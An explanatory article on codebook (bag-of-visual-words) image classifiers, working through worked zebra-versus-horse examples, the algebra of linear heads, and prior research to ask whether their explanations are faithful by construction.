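# Are explanations faithful by construction in image classifiers that count learned visual features?

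## What is a codebook classifier, and when is an explanation faithful?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Most current ones are deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of arithmetic with millions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture received its label. A codebook classifier is a variant whose last steps are simple enough to follow. It assigns small regions of the picture to a fixed set of learned visual features, counts how often each feature occurs, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. Its builders offer this sum as the explanation of the label, and they call the explanation faithful by construction because the classifier does compute that sum.

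### One image, step by step

The classifier's first component, the backbone, is a neural network, usually pretrained on a large collection of images. Given a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a zebra standing in dry grass, the backbone produces a coarse grid, say 7 by 7, with a list of a few hundred numbers at each of the 49 positions. Each position corresponds to a small region of the photograph, called a patch, and the list of numbers is the patch's feature vector. The backbone does not distinguish much between patches with similar vectors.

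Next comes the codebook, a finite set of vectors called codes. The usual way to obtain them is to collect feature vectors from many training images, group them into clusters, and keep the centre of each cluster as a code. The classifier compares each of the 49 feature vectors with every code and assigns the patch to the nearest one. "Nearest" may mean the smallest distance. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, use the angle between the vectors instead:

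q(z) = arg max over k of cos(z, c_k)

Here z is the feature vector and c_k is the k-th code. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Once every patch has its code, the photograph is reduced to 49 code numbers, and later steps can use only these numbers.

The classifier then counts the patches assigned to each code. In an invented example, 12 patches went to code 17, most of them on the zebra's flank, 30 went to code 203, mostly grass, and the other 7 went to code 88, mostly sky. The count vector has 12, 30 and 7 in the positions for those codes and zeros everywhere else. The last component, the linear head, has one weight for each pairing of a code with a class. If the weights for "zebra" are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the zebra score is 12 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.1 + 7 × 0 = 9, plus a constant that is the same for every image. The head does the same sum for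 every other class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The explanation consists of the codes' contributions, 6 of the 9 points from code 17 and 3 from code 203, with the relevant patches outlined on the photograph.

Some codebook classifiers do not count features in this strict sense. ProtoQuant gives each patch a degree of membership in every code, then keeps only the strongest match for each code in the image, so twelve equally striped patches add no more to the score than one. Its explanation is still a weighted sum, but of presence scores instead of counts.

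### From words to visual words

The scheme comes from text processing. A program can sort documents by topic surprisingly well using only the number of times each word occurs, ignoring word order. These counts are called a bag of words. Images don't come divided into words, so computer vision researchers had to create a visual equivalent.

In *Video Google* (2003), Sivic and Zisserman did this for feature films. They detected distinctive regions in each frame and described each region with a SIFT descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that summarises the directions in which brightness changes inside it. They clustered about 200,000 descriptors into roughly 16,000 "visual words" and represented each frame by its word frequencies. They dropped the most frequent 5% of visual words, just as a stop list in text retrieval drops words like "the". A user could then outline an object in one frame and retrieve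 the other frames in which it appeared. On 164 test frames from *Run Lola Run*, matching visual words instead of the descriptors themselves did not reduce retrieval performance.

A year later, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues used visual words to classify images. They followed the four steps above, describing patches, assigning them to clusters, counting, and passing the counts to a classifier. They had 1,776 photographs in seven classes (faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books) and chose a vocabulary of 1,000 clusters. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, misclassified 28% of the images. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin, misclassified 15%, and its linear version did best on every class except cars. A linear support vector machine scores an image by a weighted sum of its counts,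 so this 2004 classifier already had the same form as modern codebook classifiers.

Csurka and colleagues listed simplicity, speed and robustness to changes of viewpoint as the advantages of their method, but did not claim that the sum explained anything. They chose the vocabulary by classification accuracy and warned that their "words" need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". They also showed images that the system had labelled correctly although most of the detected points lay on the background. A zebra classifier that relies on grass would be a similar case.

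Refined versions of these models led large-scale object recognition until deep learning arrived. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that they reached up to 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, when a prediction counts as right if the correct label is among the first five guesses. Today's codebook classifiers replace the hand-designed descriptors with feature vectors from a deep network. This improves accuracy, but a deep network's feature vector may depend on far more of the image than the patch it nominally describes, whereas a SIFT descriptor depends only on the pixels in and just around its region.

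### Explaining afterwards and explaining by construction

Most explanation methods in computer vision are post hoc, meaning they take a trained classifier and estimate what drove its output. LIME, for example, perturbs an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output, while Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients to draw a heat map over the regions that mattered. An explanation by construction is a readout of the computation that produced the label, so it requires no such estimate.

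*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for preferring explanations by construction. A separate explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which those are. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misreport what the model computes. For example, a rule that cites a defendant's race can closely imitate a model that uses only age and criminal record, because the three correlate in the data. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog look essentially the same.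 Rudin's remedy is to constrain the form of the model so that it supplies its own explanation.

This argument is strongest when the inputs already have a meaning. One of Rudin's example models adds points for five facts about a prisoner, including age at release and number of prior arrests, and anyone who reads the score sheet knows what each line refers to. A codebook classifier adds points just as transparently, but it adds them for codes that a deep network produced, such as code 17 and code 203, and it isn't clear what those codes refer to. Rudin grants that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability, and asks only that a network reason with parts of the image in a way that makes its explanations real.

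*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) still divides the field into post hoc and interpretable-by-design methods, and credits the latter with faithful explanations. Post hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, but they can be, and their faithfulness can be tested. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, 2026) tested a post hoc method by inserting and deleting the concepts it had named, and reports that both changes affected the classifier's decision.

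### Faithful and convincing are different things

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating faithfulness with plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

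An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, a post hoc method that explains photographs of bees with rules written by experts. Under one rule, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, and it lacks a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. An entomologist would accept this rule, but Mirhaji and colleagues state that it does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process, so the method aims for plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a concept-based method that extracts the concept "vehicle" from a photograph of a cat. If the classifier then uses "vehicle" to reach its label, an explanation that lists "vehicle" is faithful even though it looks implausible. Rejecting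 the explanation would be a mistake, because the fault lies in the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful, for instance when it persuades a judge that a risk score rests on respectable grounds when it does not. People cannot detect the problem by inspection, because they would have to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights would reflect anything the model did.

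They are equally wary of models promoted as interpretable. They hold that a claim of inherent interpretability needs to be verified with the same tests that apply to post hoc methods. Their precedent is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns a weight to each input word. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

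Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever exist, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Their reason does not apply to the weighted sum in a codebook classifier, since the sum is the calculation itself, but it does apply to any description of the sum in words.

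### Three links between the picture and the reason

People looking at the display draw conclusions like "This image is a zebra because of the stripes on its flank." Such a conclusion depends on three separate links.

The step from counts to score is the part of the explanation that is faithful by construction, because the score is computed directly from the counts and the weights. Code 17 occurred 12 times and its weight for zebra is 0.5, so it contributed 6 points to the zebra score. Anyone with the counts and weights can check this by hand.

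Another link connects regions of the image to counts. The display outlines twelve patches on the flank and credits them with the 6 points. The classifier matched the feature vectors at those twelve grid positions to code 17, the nearest code. Whether the pixels inside the outlines produced those vectors depends on the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given feature. In many deep networks it covers most or all of the image, so the vector at a flank position may depend partly on the head or the grass. Crediting evidence to one region when the network computed it from others is called spatial leakage. Brendel and Bethge raise this objection to class activation maps, an earlier technique that also applies a linear classifier to averaged network features. They note that those features draw on the whole image, so it is unclear how the resulting heat map relates to the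 pixels underneath.

The remaining link is between the codes and their meanings. A person named code 17 "stripes" after looking at some example patches and seeing stripes in all of them; the name was not part of the classifier's training. The backbone may have grouped those patches for their high contrast, or for some statistical regularity that has no name in English. Brendel and Bethge note that two images can have similar internal representations without sharing any feature a human would recognise.

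The construction directly guarantees only the link from counts to score. Suppose code 17 also responds to the bars of zoo enclosures, and most of the zebras in the training photographs stood behind bars. Then every number in the explanation is still correct, but the stated reason, "because of the stripes on its flank", is false.

### Two related designs

Much of the evidence about the two links that aren't guaranteed comes from classifiers closely related to codebook classifiers. One kind, the part-prototype classifier, scores an image by how closely its regions match learned example parts, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the first widely known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. Its class score is a weighted sum of each part's best match. *This Looks Like That* relates these parts to the older visual words.

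A concept bottleneck model (Koh et al., *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as a bird's wing colour, and then computes the label from those predictions alone. A user can therefore correct a mistaken prediction and see how the label changes.

The concepts in a bottleneck model are named before training, but the learned codes may not match those names. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post hoc methods to trained bottleneck models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. Post hoc methods make errors of their own, so this does not prove that the concepts were meaningless, but it is a reason to test what a concept responds to, even when its name was fixed in advance.

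## What does a score linear in counts guarantee?

The guarantee for the step from counts to class score follows from a few lines of algebra, and an image of nine patches is enough to work out what it does and doesn't cover.

### From codes to patches

Suppose a codebook has three codes, which someone has named "stripes", "grass" and "hoof". The classifier assigns four patches of a photograph to stripes, three to grass and two to hoof. Its linear head chooses between zebra and horse with these weights and no constants:

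| Code | Count | Zebra weight | Points for zebra | Horse weight | Points for horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| grass | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| hoof | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| total | 9 | | 4.7 | | 1.5 |

The label is "zebra", by a margin of 3.2. For a codebook of any size, the score of class c is

S_c = b_c + Σ_k w_c,k × n_k

Here n_k is the number of patches with code k, w_c,k is the weight of that code for class c, and b_c is the constant. Each patch with code k adds one to n_k, so the sum can run over patches instead of codes:

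S_c = b_c + Σ_j w_c,k(j)

where k(j) is the code of patch j. Every patch brings the weight of its own code. The zebra score is 0.9 four times, 0.1 three times and 0.4 twice, which again makes 4.7. This second form is what allows a display to put a number on each outlined patch.

Blaschko, Hofmann and Lampert (2007), in *Efficient Subwindow Search for Object Localization*, already called this a "well-known fact". Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which scores a new image by comparing its count vector with those of the training images. Collecting the terms for each visual word gives one weight per word, and the sum over points then follows as above. The score of any rectangle in the image is the sum over the points inside it, so they located objects by searching for the rectangle with the highest sum. On test photographs known to contain a motorbike, 73% of the rectangles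 found this way overlapped a true outline by at least half. For cars the figure was 28%. The classifier had concentrated its weights on the wheels, so the best rectangle correctly located the evidence but often covered too little of the car.

### What follows from the sum

The contributions add up exactly to the score. The same holds for the margin between two classes, which decides the label. Subtracting the horse weights from the zebra weights gives 1.1 for stripes, −0.2 for grass and −0.3 for hoof. The hooves added 0.8 points to the zebra score but 1.4 to the horse score, so they counted against the zebra label, even though they appear to support it when only the zebra score is displayed.

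Anyone can also predict the effect of a different assignment without running the network. If one patch is reassigned from stripes to grass, the zebra score falls by 0.8 and the horse score rises by 0.5, so the margin drops from 3.2 to 1.9. Each further swap lowers the margin by another 1.3, and the third changes the label to "horse".

The scores do not depend on how the patches are arranged. Four stripe patches, three grass patches and two hoof patches can fill nine positions in 1,260 ways, and every arrangement gets the same two scores, including those with the hooves above the stripes. Brendel and Bethge give the example of five unconnected wheels, which would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because a linear model of this type does not require a frame or a saddle. In the nine-patch example, the highest possible zebra score, 8.1, goes to an image of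 nine stripe patches with no animal in it.

Rearranging the codes leaves the score unchanged, but cutting up a photograph and shuffling the pieces can change it, because this creates new edges and patches that straddle them may get new codes. The counts can also preserve some of the layout. Kato and Harada (2015), in *Image Reconstruction from Bag-of-Visual-Words*, took the counts of 169 overlapping patches per image and searched for the most natural arrangement, using statistics from a million other photographs. Over 101 test images, they put 26% of the visual words back in the right place, against 1.4% for a random arrangement. The linear head never compares positions, but a code for "the lower edge of a striped body" carries some information about position.

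### When separate changes add up

The sum over patches has a consequence for changes to the picture itself, which Brendel and Bethge state as an equation. Let S(x) be a class score for image x, and let δ_1, δ_2 and so on be changes to separate regions. Then

S(x) − S(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [S(x) − S(x + δ_i)]

Making all the changes at once lowers the score by the sum of the drops from making each one alone. In the example, turning a striped patch into grass lowers the zebra score by 0.8, turning a hoof into grass lowers it by 0.3, and doing both lowers it by 1.1.

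The equation is guaranteed only when the changes are far enough apart. For BagNet, a network whose features each depend on a square of q by q pixels, Brendel and Bethge require more than q pixels between the changes. With that gap, no patch's features depend on two changes, so each change affects its own group of terms in the sum. Without the gap, the equation can fail. Suppose one change blurs the left half of a striped patch and another blurs the right half. Either blur alone may leave "stripes" as the nearest code and the score unchanged, while both together make "grass" the nearest code and lower the score by 0.8.

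In a network whose receptive fields cover the whole image, no two changes to the image are far enough apart to guarantee that their effects on the score add up. The score is still a sum of the codes' weights, but that guarantees nothing about the effects of changing pixels. Even so, Brendel and Bethge's measurements show that the effects of separate changes nearly add up in some ordinary networks.

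The head must also be linear. If a small neural network processed the counts instead, the amount a hoof adds to the score could depend on how many stripes there were, so no patch would have a contribution independent of the others.

### The same scores from different contributions

The contributions are exact but not unique. The counts in the example always add up to nine, so subtracting 0.2 from every zebra weight and adding 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to the constant leaves the zebra score of every possible nine-patch image unchanged. No experiment on images can therefore tell the new head from the old one. Yet the weights are now 0.7, −0.1 and 0.2, and the contribution of grass has changed from 0.3 points in favour of "zebra" to 0.3 points against.

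| Version of the zebra head | Constant | Stripes | Grass | Hoof | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| all weights lowered by 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| weights that average zero | 4.2 | 1.73 | −1.1 | −0.13 | 4.7 |

In practice, the training procedure determines the version. Many procedures penalise the squares of the weights. If the penalty leaves out the constant, it favours the last row, where even the hooves count against "zebra"; if it includes the constant, it favours some other version. The sign of a contribution may therefore depend on whether the penalty includes the constant. Restricting the head to positive weights doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. Adding 0.2 to each horse weight and setting the constant to −1.8 removes the only negative weight in the horse column and changes no score.

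This freedom exists only if every image has the same number of patches, as when the patches come from a fixed grid. Detectors of distinctive points, like those in the early visual-word systems, find more points in some images than in others, so a constant cannot make up for the shift.

Statisticians call data with a fixed total compositional, and they have long warned against reading regression weights on such data in the usual way. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) explains that one part can grow only if another shrinks. In a codebook classifier with nine patches per image, a patch can change its code but cannot be removed. If a striped patch contributes 0.9 to the zebra score, the effect of replacing it depends on the new patch. The score falls by 0.8 if the new patch is grass and by 0.5 if it is a hoof. Painting the patch grey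 also replaces it, because the classifier gives it whichever code is nearest to grey.

The losses of 0.8 and 0.5 are differences between weights, and they are the same in every version of the head. Fiksel, Zeger and Datta (2020), in *A Transformation-free Linear Regression for Compositional Outcomes and Predictors*, recommend interpreting a regression on compositional data this way. If one part grows at the expense of another, the prediction changes by the size of the shift times the difference between their coefficients. In one of their examples, the parts are the hours of a day, and the effect of more exercise is defined only once we specify whether the time comes from sleep or from sitting.

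Stating a reference can make the contributions in a display unique. With grass as the reference, each striped patch contributes 0.8, each hoof 0.3 and each grass patch 0, on top of a constant of 0.9. The average patch in the training images could also be the reference, and a positive number would then mean "more typical of zebras than the average patch". Neither choice is more correct, but the plus and minus signs in an explanation are undefined without a stated reference.

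A fixed total can also affect what the head learns. In a simulation in *DeepCoDA* (2020), one feature had the same absolute amount in every sample. A regression on the absolute amounts correctly gave it no weight, but a regression on the proportions gave it a large weight, because its share fell whenever the others grew. Photographs may well produce the same effect. A zebra that fills the frame leaves little room for grass, so a head could learn a negative weight for grass even though zebras stand in grass as often as any other animal. The standard remedy for compositional data is to replace the parts with logarithms of their ratios. This suits count vectors badly, because most codes don't occur in a given image and zero has no logarithm. The score would also no longer be a sum over patches.

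Different weights can also fit the data about equally well when codes tend to occur together. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) trained models that add up a separate curve for each input, using synthetic data in which inputs 1, 5 and 6 drove the outcome. A model with inputs 1, 3 and 6 had almost the same error as one with the correct inputs (0.539 against 0.528), because input 5 was nearly a function of input 3, yet the two models explain the outcome differently. Similarly, if two codes both responded to stripes and nearly always had equal counts, weights of 0.9 and 0.9 would fit the training images about as well as 1.8 and 0. An unusual image in which the counts differed could distinguish these two heads, whereas no image can distinguish heads that differ only by the shift by a constant.

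How much this matters depends on what we require of a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. The readout of contributions therefore fails, since "grass counts for zebra" and "grass counts against zebra" describe heads with identical outputs. Each readout is true of the numbers stored in its own head, but the person reading the display wants to know how grass affected the decision, and the two readouts contradict each other on that. Differences between codes pass the test because they are the same in equivalent heads.

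### Scores are linear, probabilities are not

Classifiers usually report a probability, which they compute by exponentiating the class scores and dividing each result by the total. If zebra and horse are the only classes, a margin of 3.2 gives "zebra" a probability of 96%. Turning striped patches into grass one at a time lowers it to 87%, then 65%, then 33%. Each swap reduces the margin by 1.3, but the first lowers the probability by 9 percentage points and the third by 31. A patch therefore has no fixed effect on the probability, but each swap multiplies the odds of zebra against horse by about 0.27.

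A class can gain points and still become less probable. If a grass patch turns into a hoof, the zebra score rises from 4.7 to 5.0, but the horse score rises from 1.5 to 1.9, so the probability of "zebra" falls slightly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, show that this can badly mislead readers. They drew the score curves of six invented three-class models that made identical predictions, although the curves all rose in one model, all fell in another, and went in different directions in a third. They also trained a model on all live births in the United States in 2011 to predict survival or one of eleven categories of cause of death. In the usual plots, low birth weight appeared to raise the risk of almost every cause, and a medical expert asked why the causes did not differ more. After a correction that did not change the predictions,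 the curves showed that the smallest babies were less likely to die from accidents.

This is because adding the same amount to a code's weight for every class also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since all the scores change equally. In the example, adding 0.5 to both stripes weights makes them 1.4 for zebra and 0.3 for horse. Stripes now appear to be evidence for "horse", although the margin is still 3.2.

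Only a comparison of two codes across two classes stays the same under both kinds of shift. Stripes favour zebra over horse by 1.1 and grass by −0.2, so zebra's lead falls by 1.3 when a striped patch becomes grass. The most robust statement the sum supports therefore has the form "with grass here instead of stripes, zebra's lead over horse would have been 1.3 points smaller".

### Counting how many or only whether

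Janusz and colleagues replace counts with presence scores, which come from maximum pooling and reflect only each code's strongest match. If we simplify the example by giving every code that occurs a presence of 1, the zebra score becomes 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the horse score becomes 0.8.

Turning one striped patch into grass now changes nothing, because three others remain. Turning all four into grass lowers the zebra score by 0.9 and makes "horse" the label. Since each change has no effect on its own, the additivity equation fails even for changes that are far apart. The score is still an exact sum over codes, but it is no longer a sum over patches. A display that outlines only the best-matching patch doesn't show that any of the other three would have given the same score.

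The advantage of maximum pooling is that the presence scores have no fixed total, so a constant cannot absorb a shift of all the weights, and a code can disappear without another replacing it. The shift shared by all classes is still possible wherever the restrictions on the weights allow it.

The choice also affects what a network learns to use. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) argue that averaging rewards a network for finding every part that helps identify an object, whereas a maximum rewards it for finding just one. They trained the same architecture both ways on ImageNet. Classification error was 35.0% with averaging and 35.6% with the maximum. When the network also had to locate the object and had five guesses, error was 43.0% with averaging and 45.3% with the maximum. The localization result agrees with their argument,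 though the gap is small.

### Any linear head gives an exact sum

The main objection to "faithful by construction" is that the derivation hardly needs the codebook. Zhou and colleagues carried it out for ordinary networks that average each feature over all positions and pass the averages to a linear layer. If f_k(x, y) is the value of feature k at position (x, y), then, apart from a constant factor,

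S_c = Σ_k w_c,k Σ_x,y f_k(x, y) = Σ_x,y [Σ_k w_c,k f_k(x, y)]

The bracket is the exact contribution of one position. These contributions, drawn over the photograph, form the class activation map. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) extends the idea to any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without averaging. The method, HiResCAM, multiplies each feature value by its own weight and adds up the products at each position. The result is an intermediate step in computing the score, so Draelos and Carin conclude that it is guaranteed to highlight only locations that the model used. If they are right, a large share of ordinary image networks already have faithful explanations, and a codebook adds nothing to faithfulness.

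Exactness does rule out one real error. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network with all the weights connecting the lower part of the last feature map to the classifier fixed at zero, so the bottom strip of the photograph could not affect the score. Grad-CAM and related methods still highlighted objects in that strip, because they give each feature one weight for the whole map. HiResCAM uses a separate weight for each position, and that weight is zero wherever the connection is missing.

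The same network also shows why an exact sum over positions in the feature map is not an exact sum over pixels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut off 9 of the map's 14 rows (64%), but only 24% of the photograph lost all influence on the score. Earlier layers had already carried information from the other pixels under those nine rows to the rows that were still connected. HiResCAM would assign zero to all nine rows, so its map, enlarged to the size of the photograph, would mark almost two thirds of the picture as irrelevant, including a broad band that can still change the score. Draelos and Carin justify the enlargement by saying that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. That is a reasonable approximation, but their proof doesn't cover it, so their guarantee holds only for positions in the feature map.

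Codebook classifiers have the same gap, as an extreme case shows. A backbone could run any opaque classifier and output its final answer at each of nine positions. The codebook would have one code per class, and each code would have a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. A photograph that the opaque classifier labels "zebra" would then get nine "zebra" codes and a zebra score of 9, with exactly 1 point from each patch. The score would still be an exact sum of patch contributions and would still ignore how the patches are arranged, but the explanation wouldn't show why the opaque classifier chose "zebra". Anyone can recast any classifier this way, so exactness alone cannot make an explanation faithful to the image.

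The codebook restricts the head to responding only when a patch changes its code, whereas a linear layer on averaged features responds to every small change in every feature. Nine patches and three codes allow 55 count vectors, so the example classifier can produce at most 55 pairs of scores. Two patches with the same code always contribute the same amount, so a table with one row per code describes the head completely. An auditor can study each code once instead of every position in every image.

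That table is informative about photographs only if the codes are informative about them. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, therefore ask that the sum be exact and that each term depend only on the pixels the explanation attributes it to. After they painted over a part with the mean colour, an existing part-based classifier still gave that part 99% of its original evidence.

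## How are these classifiers built, and how accurate are they?

BagNet meets both conditions, but it has no codebook to sort its patches into a manageable number of features. Most networks with a codebook let information from the whole image affect each patch's representation, and most also replace hard assignment or counting with something easier to train or more accurate.

### BagNet: small patches, no codes

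Brendel and Bethge built BagNet from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. In such a network, a feature's receptive field, the area of the image it depends on, grows mainly through 3-by-3 convolutions, which combine the features at each position with those of its eight neighbours. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of these with 1-by-1 convolutions, which use only the position itself. This limited the receptive field to a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

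BagNet computes 2,048 features for each square of the image, and a linear layer turns them into one score per class. Averaging these scores over all squares gives the class scores for the image. With 17-pixel squares, BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its first five guesses for 80.5% of images. This equals AlexNet, whose success in 2012 turned computer vision towards deep learning. With 33-pixel squares, BagNet's accuracy rose to 87.6%. VGG-16, an ordinary deep network in the same paper, reached 90.1%, so ignoring everything larger than 33 pixels reduced accuracy surprisingly little. BagNet processes about 155 images per second, against 570 for ResNet-50, because it keeps a finer grid of positions.

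Brendel and Bethge mention that they could have added explicit visual words, but they saw no benefit for interpretability. They report no experiment to support this, and it depends on their definition of interpretability, which covers only how a model combines the evidence from its patches. A codebook of visual words doesn't change that, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the patches that favour "zebra" have in common.

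In an appendix experiment that comes close to discretisation, they replaced each patch's score for a class with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the class score became a count of the patches in favour. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original, so the exact strength of a patch's evidence matters much less than whether the patch provides any.

### Why a codebook is hard to train

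A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each learned number would change the error, then moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. Assigning each patch to its nearest code interrupts this process. Suppose a patch should be assigned to the code for grass, but its feature vector has a cosine of 0.80 with the code for stripes and 0.75 with the code for grass. A tiny change to the vector leaves stripes the nearest code, so the counts and the error stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and training doesn't adjust the backbone to correct the mistake.

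One way around this is the straight-through estimator. The network computes its output from the code, but during training the gradient passes straight to the backbone as if the code were the original feature vector. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?*, by Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists biased gradients among the method's known drawbacks. Another solution is soft assignment, where each patch belongs to every code to a degree that changes smoothly. The designer can also fit the codebook to the features of a trained backbone and leave the backbone unchanged, so no gradient needs to pass through the choice of code.

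Codes in a codebook also tend to go unused. The usual training loss moves each code towards the feature vectors assigned to it. A code that starts far from all the data is assigned none, so training never moves it. Bubeck and colleagues measured this effect in tokenizers, networks that compress an image into a grid of vectors or codes from which a second network can rebuild it. They trained ten families of tokenizers on twelve medical datasets. In VQGAN, a standard design, the test images used 79% of the codes when each grid position covered 4 by 4 pixels, but only 1.2% when it covered 16 by 16.

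Most newer designs kept codebook usage near 100%. SimVQ, for example, computes all its codes through one shared linear layer, so an update prompted by one code moves the others too. But high usage does not guarantee a good codebook. Some methods round each number in the feature vector instead of searching for the nearest code. They used nearly all their possible codes, but those codes lay far from the actual feature vectors.

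### The first codebook networks

*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, by Nakka and Salzmann (2019), uses soft assignment. For a feature vector x and codes b_1, b_2 and so on, the degree of membership in code k is

a_k(x) = exp(−α‖x − b_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−α‖x − b_j‖²)

The memberships of each patch add up to 1. α controls how strongly the nearest code dominates, and Nakka and Salzmann set it to 100. At that setting, if the two nearest codes lie at squared distances of 0.10 and 0.12 and all others are far away, the patch has a membership of 0.88 in the first and 0.12 in the second. The network averages the memberships over all positions and passes the averages to a linear layer.

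The score is therefore exactly linear in these soft counts and is still a sum over patches. But two patches with the same nearest code can now contribute different amounts, so an auditor can no longer look up a patch's contribution in a table with one weight per code.

The codes in this network represent whole objects rather than parts. Nakka and Salzmann clustered the averaged features of whole training images within each class, then used an image generator to produce a picture for each cluster. A code for "shirt" looks like an entire shirt. On four datasets of small images with ten classes each, accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below to 0.4 points above that of the same network without a codebook. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 87.95% with the codebook and 87.54% without it.

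*NeuroView* (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) describes its method as vector quantisation, which means replacing vectors with codes, but the method has no shared codebook. It squashes the output of every unit in every layer to between 0 and 1, takes each unit's maximum or average over the image, and feeds all the results into one wide linear classifier. The weights can be negative, so units that respond to sky count against "ballroom". On ten classes of scenes, the ResNet-18 version scored 93.1% and the original network 93.7%. The AlexNet version scored ten points higher than the original, which may be due more to how well the original was trained than to the design.

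NeuroView's weights also understate the effect of the early layers. An early unit affects the score directly through its own weight and indirectly through every later unit that depends on it, but the explanation includes only the direct effect.

*Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition*, by Xiao, Ding and Liu (2022), starts from ProtoPNet, in which each learned part belongs to one class. Xiao and colleagues removed the training term that kept the parts of different classes apart, so that "dog" and "wolf" could share a visual word. Every ten passes through the data, they replaced each word with the nearest feature vector from a real training patch, so that people could look at the patch. As in ProtoPNet, each word affects the score only through its best match in the image.

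Xiao and colleagues also trained the words to highlight the same regions as a Grad-CAM map of an ordinary ResNet-34. Training therefore uses a post hoc estimate, which the model was meant to make unnecessary. Accuracy fell by 2.8 to 6.4 points on five of the six datasets, including from 79.0% to 73.8% on dog breeds and from 98.2% to 91.8% on flowers. It rose by 2.4 points on the sixth, STL10.

### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

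*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) works like a scoring sheet in which each visual feature present in the image adds points to a class and no feature can subtract points. It has no separate codebook, because each of the backbone's output channels serves as a code. In the ConvNeXt-Tiny version, a softmax turns the 768 channel values at each position into memberships that add up to 1.

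Training starts without labels. The procedure makes two altered versions of each image, for instance with different colours, and compares the memberships of corresponding patches. The loss is the negative logarithm of their dot product. It reaches zero only if both versions of the patch belong entirely to the same code. If both are split evenly between the same two codes, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the two versions have identical memberships. The loss thus pushes each patch towards belonging to a single code. Putting every patch of every image into one code would also minimise this loss, so a second loss penalises codes that do not appear in a batch of images.

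In the second stage, the backbone and the linear head train together on the labels. To score each class, PIP-Net takes each code's maximum membership over the image, multiplies it by a weight of zero or more, and adds up the results. During training, the scores go through a logarithm that reduces the benefit of large weights, and more than 99% of the weights end up at zero. On CUB, a standard dataset of 200 bird species, the whole model uses 495 codes, and a typical explanation has about four lines for the predicted species.

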